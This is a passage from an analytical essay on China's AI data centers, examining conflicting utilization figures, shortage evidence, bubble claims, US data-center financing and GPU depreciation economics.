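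| About 30% | AI research institute of Inspur, for 2025 | Average GPU utilization, by Guo's account | Inspur sells AI servers |
| Under 30% | Tencent Cloud, 2026 | Share of nameplate capacity delivered | Rents out computing power and sells cloud services |

The ministry's 71.4% is weak evidence about idle AI cards, because it is based on racks and includes ordinary data centers. Inspur's figure is hard to interpret because Guo presents it as GPU utilization, while 赛格大道 calls it the average use rate of computing power, which could also refer to card-hours. Guancha's *中国算力过剩是个伪命题* (2026), an article that calls Chinese compute overcapacity a false problem, distinguishes five meanings of utilization, including the share of computing power that turns into paid orders.

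Zhang Jin, general manager of Tencent Cloud's solutions business, explains the company's figure by multiplying nominal computing power by two coefficients, one for how fast the chips run and one for how fully they are loaded. Zhang puts the first at 0.6 on average and the second at 0.5, which leaves 30% of nominal capacity. According to 科技四少, Tencent Cloud attributes the losses to network faults, fragmented chip memory and pauses between the two stages of inference.

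In Zhang's formula, a load coefficient of 0.5 means that about half the capacity is idle. The rest of the loss comes from chips working below their theoretical speed, so 科技四少 misreads the formula when it concludes that 70 of every 100 yuan spent on computing power buys idle capacity. If customers filled every center, the formula would still give only 60%. The efficiency figure of 0.6 looks high for training, where CAICT considers 40–50% of theoretical speed rather good, so Tencent Cloud may define efficiency differently.

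The essay also treats the Tencent, Inspur and CAICT figures as independent confirmation of one another, although Tencent's 30% includes chips running slowly and CAICT's 36.8% is a ratio of card-hours. The nearest equivalent in Zhang's formula is the 50% load. Low use is not limited to China. 机器之心's *意外！79%企业GPU利用率竟不足一半* (2026) reports surveys in which 79% of business respondents said their GPUs were idle at least half the time.

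CAICT's figure is the most useful of the four for judging demand, but like TMTPost's earlier one, it probably leaves out most of China's cards. Its 3.8 billion card-hours equal about 434,000 cards available all year, less than half the number Caijing estimated China had added in 2024 alone. CAICT itself cites an IDC estimate that over 2.7 million accelerators were sold in China that year.

The 434,000 cards in CAICT's figure can also be compared with national capacity, which was 788 EFLOPS in mid-2025. An H100 can perform roughly a quadrillion 16-bit operations a second, or one petaflop, so that capacity would have required about 800,000 H100s or 2.5 million of the older A100s. The cards would therefore have been between a sixth and a little over half of the national stock, and probably closer to a sixth, because export controls kept most Chinese buyers from the fastest chips.

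Guo, Economic Daily, 赛格大道 and 科技四少 all quote the 36.8% without saying which centers it covers or whether a rented but inactive card counts as used. One possible clue to the coverage is that 赛格大道 and 科技四少 both call the 3.8 billion 共算量 ("shared compute") instead of the expected, near-identical 供算量 ("compute supplied"). This is probably a typing error, but if it isn't, the figure may cover only centers that offer computing power to outsiders, which would explain why it is so small.

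The percentage is also not accurate to a decimal place. It is 1.4 divided by 3.8, and because both numbers are rounded, the true ratio could be anywhere from 35% to 39%. The reported percentage is slightly above TMTPost's 32% for the first half of 2024. The total supply of card-hours, at an annual rate, is only 12% higher than TMTPost's, which is implausible for a country adding chips so quickly. Either the two figures cover different centers or both miss most of the new capacity.

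Guo contrasts the 36.8% with an expected vacancy rate of 1% in North American data centers. The two figures are not comparable, because a vacancy rate measures unrented space. A tenant who fills a hall with idle cards lowers both the vacancy rate and the card-hour use rate.

### The evidence of a shortage

China's daily token use rose from about 100 billion in early 2024 to about 140 trillion in March 2026, according to 文 (2026), *绿色算力发展研究报告：2026年我国日均词元调用量约140万亿*, which summarizes a CAICT report. 李 (2026), *从1000亿到500万亿*, puts it at about 500 trillion in June 2026. Use may have more than tripled in three months, but the two counts may also differ in what they include.

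Token use started from almost nothing, so growth on this scale does not by itself prove a shortage. A model performs roughly two calculations per token for each parameter it uses. If a typical model uses 30 billion parameters and the chips reach a fifth of their theoretical speed, the tokens of early 2024 would have needed less than half an EFLOPS of nameplate capacity. Those of March 2026 would have needed about 490, a quarter of the national total, and those of June about 1,740, or four-fifths. Smaller models and the reuse of stored results would lower these figures considerably, and training would raise them. Still, demand rising this fast could take a country from plenty of idle cards in 2024 to a real shortage two years later.

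Companies describe a shortage. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, told investors that almost no card in Alibaba Cloud's servers was idle, according to 赛格大道. Economic Daily reports that a leading model developer stopped accepting new subscribers because it was close to its computing capacity. In Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026), a Tencent Financial Cloud executive says that demand is growing three times as fast as supply. The suspended subscriptions are more convincing evidence than the executives' statements, because turning away paying customers loses revenue, while sellers of computing power like to report strong demand.

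Rental prices make a general glut unlikely. A server with eight H100s, by then old Nvidia cards, was listed by SMM at 76,000 yuan a month in August 2026, compared with about 75,000 in October 2024. If rents had followed the industry veteran's rule of an 80% fall over five years, the August 2026 price would have been about 42,000. The two prices come from different sources and may involve different contract terms.

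The compute shortage is partly a chip shortage. 赛格大道 estimates that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC can produce about 2.6 million AI chips a year, while demand for domestic ones exceeds 4.2 million. Chinese firms have also gone abroad for computing capacity. In Johor, Malaysia, about a third of the $49 billion invested in computing has Chinese backing, including over $2.1 billion from ByteDance. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, forecasts that large Chinese internet companies will double their overseas leasing between 2026 and 2029, to nearly 4 gigawatts. That excludes hundreds of thousands of GPUs they rent from Western cloud companies. Some of this overseas capacity serves foreign users, so not all of it reflects a shortage in China.

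Guo's estimate of the national gap is less persuasive because it compares demand for high-end AI compute with a supply figure that includes every kind of AI chip, including chips that customers avoid. The estimate uses expected demand of 2,576.5 EFLOPS in 2026 and the 2,185 EFLOPS available in June. By that measure, the shortage had disappeared by the end of September, when the ministry counted 2,592 EFLOPS.

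### Which centers are full and which are empty

Guo's commentary gives the most detailed breakdown, starting with who runs the centers. The three telecom operators, with 28% of the market, are profitable overall, whereas in 2024 Caijing reported that their clusters, like those of local governments, suffered most from the surplus. China Mobile's revenue from AI computing services rose by 130% in the first half of 2026. Public cloud companies hold another 25% and are close to turning a profit. Independent computing companies hold 22%. The leading ones have rented out 70–80% of the capacity in their best projects in advance, while many smaller ones lose money. Most of the idle capacity belongs to these smaller firms, traditional data centers and local-government platforms.

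Economic Daily gives the same account two weeks later in almost the same words, so it is probably not independent evidence. The account is also hard to reconcile with the 36.8% national utilization rate that both articles quote. If telecom and cloud companies were running at full capacity and their market share matched their share of cards, national utilization would be at least 53% even if every other card were idle. Either these companies have more spare capacity than the articles suggest or CAICT's figure leaves out many of their cards.

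According to Guo, centers with Nvidia or Huawei Ascend cards run at or near full capacity and have customers waiting for new machines, while most centers with smaller brands stand idle. The smaller brands lack software tools and technical support, and customers do not want to risk moving a working model onto their chips. In 2024, by contrast, even centers with H100s could not find customers.

Geography seems to explain some of the idleness too. According to market estimates Guo cites, western China has 32.6% of the country's AI compute but only about 11% of the demand, while the east has 55.9% of the compute and 74% of the demand. If every region had to serve its own customers, the east would run out of capacity while three-quarters of the west's compute was still idle. But training and image generation can move west, so the problem is smaller than these shares suggest.

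Size predicts utilization less well than the structural-mismatch account suggests, since that account implies large clusters should be in short supply. Guo reports that clusters of 10,000 cards or more generally have over 70% of their racks equipped, but their servers are only 25–40% utilized. That is slightly below the 25–45% at most state-owned and western thousand-card centers, while the best thousand-card centers reach 60–85%. Centers with fewer than 500 cards compete mainly on price, and most lose money.

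Good management can raise utilization at some small centers. Economic Daily describes a center where staff did not understand the software and utilization stayed low until the supplier's engineers moved in and raised it above 80%. CAICT reports that a center in Lichuan, a county-level city in central China's Wuling Mountains, passed 80% utilization within three months of offering DeepSeek's models. CAICT chose Lichuan as a model case, so it is hardly typical, but it shows that free models can bring customers to a remote center.

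Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia with cheap power near Beijing, also complicates the idea that western China has too many data centers. 赛格大道 lists DeepSeek, ByteDance, Alibaba, Huawei and Apple among the companies drawn to Ulanqab and two other inland cities. The essay also reports that Ulanqab had 1.2 gigawatts of data center capacity online in 2025 and 12.5 gigawatts by June 2026, including planned capacity, so much of the increase has not been built yet. Large tenants may make Ulanqab less risky than a county without customers, but they can cancel or delay their plans.

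### A mismatch or a bubble?

Supporters of the structural-mismatch account see these contrasts as proof that China does not have too much computing power. Guancha argues that the country lacks high-quality compute and can't absorb the low-quality kind. This may be true nationally, but it does not excuse the people who built the empty centers. Economic Daily also blames a mismatch, but it says that many projects began without a clear idea of their customers and that local demand turned out to be far smaller than planned capacity, which is what critics mean when they say a city overbuilt.

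SemiAnalysis disputes the belief that "China is empty" based on a building-by-building count. Everlyn and colleagues put China's data center capacity at over 24 gigawatts, with ByteDance occupying about a fifth of it. They acknowledge that vacancy is high and that developers compete heavily on price. In their view, the industry developed by renting small amounts of space to many customers, which left halls empty even as AI companies ran short of capacity.

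The count is good evidence that large tenants are filling data centers quickly, but it does not show how many AI cards are idle. It includes ordinary data centers and measures space and power, so a hall that ByteDance rents counts as occupied even if its cards are idle. SemiAnalysis also sells the database that the article introduces, which gives it a commercial interest in arguing that others have misunderstood the market.

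Those who still see a bubble point to company accounts. 科技四少 cites Aoruide, a listed company that wrote off its entire investment in a computing firm after the firm's project stopped operating. Pingzhi Information, which moved into computing from digital reading, announced nine successful bids but signed formal contracts for only three. It expected to lose 130–190 million yuan in 2025, partly because it planned to change its equipment depreciation period. Sinnet, a data center operator, lost about 759 million yuan that year after opening a record 26,000 racks. Only about 60% of its racks were occupied.

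Of these losses, only Aoruide's is a direct write-off of a computing project. Sinnet also runs ordinary data centers, and Pingzhi's revenue had fallen by more than half between 2021 and 2024. 科技四少 also reports that gross margins fell at 59 of 99 listed companies linked to compute rental. It gives this share as 56.6%, though 59 of 99 is 59.6%. Margins can fall because of price competition as well as idle machines. But Paratera, which is in the same business, reported 90–95% utilization in 2025, and its profit rose more than 800%.

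The bubble argument also depends on how quickly the equipment loses value. 科技四少 cites warnings that AI hardware may soon have to pay for itself within two years, as Nvidia now releases new chips every 12 months. Yet Guo reports that some high-end cards still sell for 70% of their original price after five years. A shortage can keep old Nvidia cards valuable while it lasts, but it has done little for owners of lesser brands, whose cards still sit idle.

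## What the idle centers imply for AI bubbles and for scaling

Commentators abroad soon treated China's idle centers as a warning about AI investment everywhere. EMARKETER's *From boom to bust*, a market research briefing based on MIT Technology Review's investigation, called them a "cautionary tale for US hyperscalers", the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The argument runs roughly like this:

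1. Chinese investors built centers for customers they expected, not customers they had signed.
2. Demand came late, or for a different kind of computing.
3. The equipment lost value while it sat idle.
4. Investors elsewhere are also building for expected demand, with equipment that also loses value.
5. So other AI build-outs face the same risk.

The first three premises fit many Chinese rental centers. The fourth needs separate evidence from each country, so empty data halls in Gansu can't establish it elsewhere.

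TechRadar raised a different danger, that China's surplus might reach the wider market and hurt data center developers elsewhere. That has not happened so far. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) reports that the price of a one-year contract for an Nvidia H100 rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026.

### What Joe Tsai said

Joe Tsai, the chairman of Alibaba, gave the best-known warning at an HSBC summit in Hong Kong on 25 March 2025. "I start to see the beginning of some kind of bubble," he said, according to The Edge Malaysia's *Alibaba’s Tsai warns of ‘bubble’ in AI data centre build-out* (2025). He worried that developers were building data centers "on spec" and that funds were raising money for projects with no customers signed up.

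Tsai was talking mainly about the United States. He was "astounded" by the sums being discussed there and thought $500 billion was not entirely necessary. The Reuters report, Wu and Li's *Alibaba says to restart hiring, sees signs of start of AI bubble*, also ties the warning to American announcements. The Edge Malaysia paraphrases him as describing a rush "from the US to Asia", but his quoted remark about building on spec does not name a country. Tsai does not mention China's idle centers in either article, and MIT Technology Review published its investigation only the next day.

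Tsai also had a commercial interest in the subject. Meyer (2025), in *Alibaba's chair issues 'bubble' warning about U.S. AI investments*, detected "a hint of a taunt", since Alibaba was promoting small models that need less computing power. Alibaba was itself planning to invest at least 380 billion yuan over three years. Still, many Chinese rental centers went wrong by building without signed customers, and one can check the American figures for the same problem.

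### Three meanings of "bubble"

People who call AI investment a bubble may mean that some capacity is wasted, that total capacity exceeds demand, or that investors have paid or borrowed more than the assets can earn back. Any of these can be true without the others. For example, a country can be short of computing power while some of its centers sit empty, and a full center can go bankrupt if rents are too low.

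China has wasted some capacity. *Chine. Des centres de données vides* (Ferrario, 2026), an article on empty data centers as a new form of Chinese overcapacity, cites a state-run magazine that found three centers in one central province with six times the capacity needed to meet expected local demand. The article also describes Lotus Holdings, a monosodium glutamate maker that rents out computing power. Lotus said its equipment was running at nearly 90% of capacity, and in December 2025 it ordered several thousand more cards. Several customers then ended their contracts, and in July 2026 the new cards were still in their packaging. Lotus is a more useful warning for other countries than a county server hall that never had a customer, because it expanded in response to real demand. Chinese customers usually sign for one year, while operators expect to take eight years on average to recover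 a center's costs.

Whether total capacity exceeded demand depends on the year. Falling rents and low use of available card-hours point to a surplus in the rental market in 2024. By 2026, rents for old Nvidia cards were holding steady and a leading developer was turning subscribers away, so a national surplus of useful computing power is unlikely.

The evidence on debts is the hardest to interpret. Hengrun, an industrial group that moved into compute rental, reported that depreciation took up almost all of that business's margin in 2025, according to Ferrario. Everlyn and colleagues report that Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu all had negative free cash flow in the second quarter of 2026, the first time on record that all three had spent more than their operations brought in. Neither fact shows that a borrower can't repay. A wave of defaults would be good evidence of bad debts, but a lack of defaults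 proves little in China, because banks may be rolling over bad loans to unprofitable firms. The Dallas Fed sees mounting evidence of this "zombie lending". Rhodium Group's *The Banks Behind the China Shock* gives the example of a local-government financing company in Guizhou whose banks extended 15.6 billion yuan of loans by 20 years, at rates as low as 3%, less than half what bond investors were demanding.

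### Full halls and borrowed money in the United States

American data centers are nearly full. *Data center demand exceeds expectations* (Steele, 2026), written for the property broker JLL, reports that vacancy in North America has been 1% for three years. Builders had 66 gigawatts under construction in mid-2026, and 95% of it had a committed user. Hyperscalers account for 59% of this year's tenant demand and are building another 28 gigawatts for their own use. Neoclouds, companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, account for 11% of tenant demand, and AI developers account for 7%.

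JLL's *North America Data Center Report Midyear 2026* (Batson and Davalos, 2026) answers fears of a bubble by citing 99% occupancy and the profitability of the largest tenants. JLL earns fees from data center deals and has an interest in keeping confidence high, but its occupancy figure would have to be wrong by a huge margin for American halls to resemble the Chinese rental centers of 2024. The figure is good evidence that developers aren't building empty halls, but weak evidence that the investment will pay, because a tenant can fill a hall with cards that earn too little.

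Pre-leasing moves this risk from the developer to the tenant. If AI revenue disappoints, a hyperscaler can pay the rent out of its other profits, but a neocloud may have no other profits. Lenders already charge more and lend less when the tenant is weaker. Batson and Davalos report that construction loans for projects with the strongest tenants cost a little over two percentage points above benchmark rates and cover up to 85% of the building cost. Loans for projects with weaker tenants cost another two to three points and cover 70–80%.

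Companies can also cancel their commitments. In February 2025, analysts at TD Cowen cited signs that Microsoft had cancelled some leases in the US, according to The Edge Malaysia. Vacancy stayed at 1%, but demand was growing fast, and several large cancellations during a slump would be harder to absorb.

Many of the tenants also depend on one another. Steele writes that AI developers lease capacity from hyperscalers, which in turn obtain capacity from neoclouds, and takes this as a sign of scarcity "rather than systemic risk". But the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that stress in one area is increasingly likely to spread to another. Both views can be right, because scarcity gives companies a reason to share capacity, and the same contracts could pass one developer's missed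 payments on to its suppliers and their lenders.

The Bank of England estimates that hyperscalers will issue over $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice as much as in 2025 and about 8% of all bonds from investment-grade companies, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). *‘Not everybody always wins’* (Dina, 2026) cites a Bank figure of about $450 billion in AI debt issued by the start of October, which presumably covers more kinds of borrower. The Bank did not forecast a crash, and it judged the British financial system resilient. Its governor, Andrew Bailey, said in November that AI investment threatens stability if markets overvalue the returns or if profits arrive late, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026). Late revenue hurt China's rental centers, and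 more money is at stake in America. *Are Data Centers the Solution to China’s Renewables Excess Capacity?* (Ma, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the top American hyperscalers outspend China's four largest firms on AI infrastructure by about eight to one.

### Fiber could wait for customers

Optimists compare idle centers to the optical fiber that American companies laid during the internet boom of the late 1990s. Sixth Tone notes that by some estimates 85–95% of it went unused after the crash, but the cheap capacity later helped Google, Facebook and Netflix grow. The article suggests that China's centers could likewise offer cheap computing to startups in poorer regions. Even if they do, the people who paid for the centers may get nothing, because later users of an overbuilt network benefit from its first owners' losses.

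The comparison with dark fiber works better for buildings and power connections than for chips, which account for most of the spending. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) finds that Nvidia's server racks make up most of the cost of a modern AI data center. A chip left idle for five years will still work, as fiber does, but it will have to compete with several newer generations.

Physical wear is a minor problem for GPU owners. Zeoli cites a research cluster whose operators replaced only 0.36% of its A100 cards a year, and notes that Google kept an older chip, the P100, in service for nine years. Falling prices hurt owners more. An A100 rented for $4.10 an hour in 2020 and for $1.02–1.58 in 2026. *DumpsterCluster* (2026), a paper on running language models on second-hand cards, found that by March 2026 an A100 resold for 84% less than its launch price and the older V100 for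 99% less.

Idle time costs an owner most when a card is new, because rents are highest then. Zeoli estimates that an H100 bought in late 2023 for $40,000, including its share of the server and network, would earn about $101,000 over six years after running costs if it were busy 70% of the time. Half of that would come in the first two years. An owner who found no customers until the third year would lose that half, however strong demand later became.

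How quickly an owner should write off the purchase price is the subject of a long dispute. Spreading the $40,000 evenly over six years gives a yearly cost of $6,667, and spreading it over three gives $13,333. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025), a paper on the economics of inference, divides the hourly cost of a card by its use rate to get the cost of each hour that is actually used. Applied to Zeoli's card, the method gives these results:

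| Write-off period | Yearly cost per card | Yearly cost of 1,000 cards | Cost per used hour, card busy 70% of the time | Cost per used hour, card busy 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six years | $6,667 | $6.7 million | $1.09 | $2.54 |
| Three years | $13,333 | $13.3 million | $2.17 | $5.07 |

At a rent of $2.35 an hour, less $0.40 for running costs, the owner has $1.95 left to cover the purchase price. Among these cases, that is enough only when the card lasts six years and is busy 70% of the time. Cutting use from 70% to 30% multiplies the purchase cost per hour of use by 2.3, while halving the card's life doubles it. A card busy 70% of the time takes a little over three years to earn back its price, and a card busy 30% of the time takes almost eight. The dispute over depreciation therefore matters most for busy data centers, because one with 30% use loses money whether its cards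 last three years or six.

The owner has paid the same amount whatever the depreciation schedule, but the choice matters to investors because a longer schedule moves costs into later years and makes current profits look better. Michael Burry, the investor known from *The Big Short*, estimates that the largest technology companies will understate depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, replies that software can keep old hardware productive for longer. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, argues that the fact that old chips still work does not prove that the accounting is right or that the investment earns enough.

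Zeoli thinks a six-year depreciation period is reasonable but objects to spreading the expense evenly when most of the cash comes early. In a fleet growing by 75% a year, most cards are new and earning well, so depreciation equals only 29% of the cash they generate. If growth stopped, that share would rise to 40%. Profits would then shrink even if no chips failed and no customers left, so today's margins are a poor guide to margins in a slowdown.

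However, *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* estimates that a new AI data center can pay for itself in about a year at on-demand prices, with a considerable margin for error. An owner who recovers the cost that fast need not worry much about a three-year life. But on-demand prices are usually higher than those in long contracts, and an owner earns them only while customers keep coming.

### Overcapacity made by credit

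China may also be a poor model for other countries because its banks finance overcapacity in many industries. Rhodium Group argues that Beijing and local governments steer loans toward favored sectors, and that state guarantees protect lenders and borrowers from their mistakes. In the chemical industry, operating profits fell 55% between 2021 and 2025 while liabilities rose 43%. In a market economy, results like these would normally push companies to cut production or close.

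Rhodium's article is about manufacturing, and Ferrario extends its argument to data centers. Fixed investment in China fell by 6.7% in the first seven months of 2026, but investment in the category that includes data centers grew by more than a quarter in the first half of the year. According to The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough*, President Xi Jinping complained about such investment at a party meeting, asking whether every province really had to develop AI, computing power and new energy vehicles.

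The credit view fits the local-government projects well and helps explain why construction continued after the first reports of empty centers. It explains the loss of customers less well. Small developers gave up training their own models because the results were not worth the cost, and political lending did not force Lotus's customers to leave. H100 rents also fell in America. The lesson for other countries is therefore narrower than the warnings suggest. American investors are more likely to stop when they lose money, but until then they can misjudge the timing of demand just as badly.

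### Three assumptions about scaling

Much AI investment rests on the belief that developers can keep improving models by training them with more computing power. Idle centers provide no evidence on this, because testing it requires comparing models trained with different amounts of compute. Chinese developers cut back on pre-training in 2024 because they doubted the returns, but a larger training run can produce a better model and still lose money. DeepSeek's efficiency doesn't show that extra compute has stopped helping either, since a developer with a more efficient method may still get a better model by using more compute.

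Investors also assumed that demand would fill whatever they built, which was false for many Chinese centers in 2024. National demand then grew as optimists had expected, with daily token use rising more than a thousandfold in about two years, but it did not fill many of the centers. The new customers wanted Nvidia or Huawei cards and competent operators. Some centers had neither, and those with both had already missed the period of highest rents.

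The Chinese case weakens the assumption that a country's nameplate capacity predicts its strength in AI. Even the size of China's capacity is uncertain. Che reported in October 2024 that CAICT credited China with 26% of the world's computing power, while Guo gives 14.5% for the end of 2025, against 68.9% for the United States. The two figures for China probably count different things, since its share can hardly have fallen by nearly half during a building boom. China's 24 gigawatts of electrical capacity are about 43% of the 56 that Everlyn and colleagues count in the United States, but by Guo's shares, China has only 21% as much computing power as the United States.

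The Strategist uses the idle western centers to dispute a claim it attributes to Elon Musk, that abundant energy could win China the AI race. Electricity doesn't help a center whose chips customers avoid. Yet Chinese models are much closer to American ones than Guo's figures would suggest. According to Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, the gap between the best models shrank from 12–14 months to two to three while Washington was tightening chip controls. Nameplate capacity therefore misleads in both directions, because it includes cards that nobody wants and leaves out what good developers can do with fewer.

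Angela Zhang, a legal scholar, goes further and calls overcapacity China's biggest advantage in AI. *Overcapacity is China's biggest AI advantage* (Asia Global Institute, 2026), a summary of her argument, attributes the benefit to cheap electric cars, drones and robots, which spread quickly and collect data for training AI that works in the physical world. Unused GPUs collect no data, so the argument barely applies to the idle centers. The narrow gap between models also doesn't show that compute is unimportant, because Chinese companies rent additional GPUs from Western cloud providers, and China's domestic totals leave these out.
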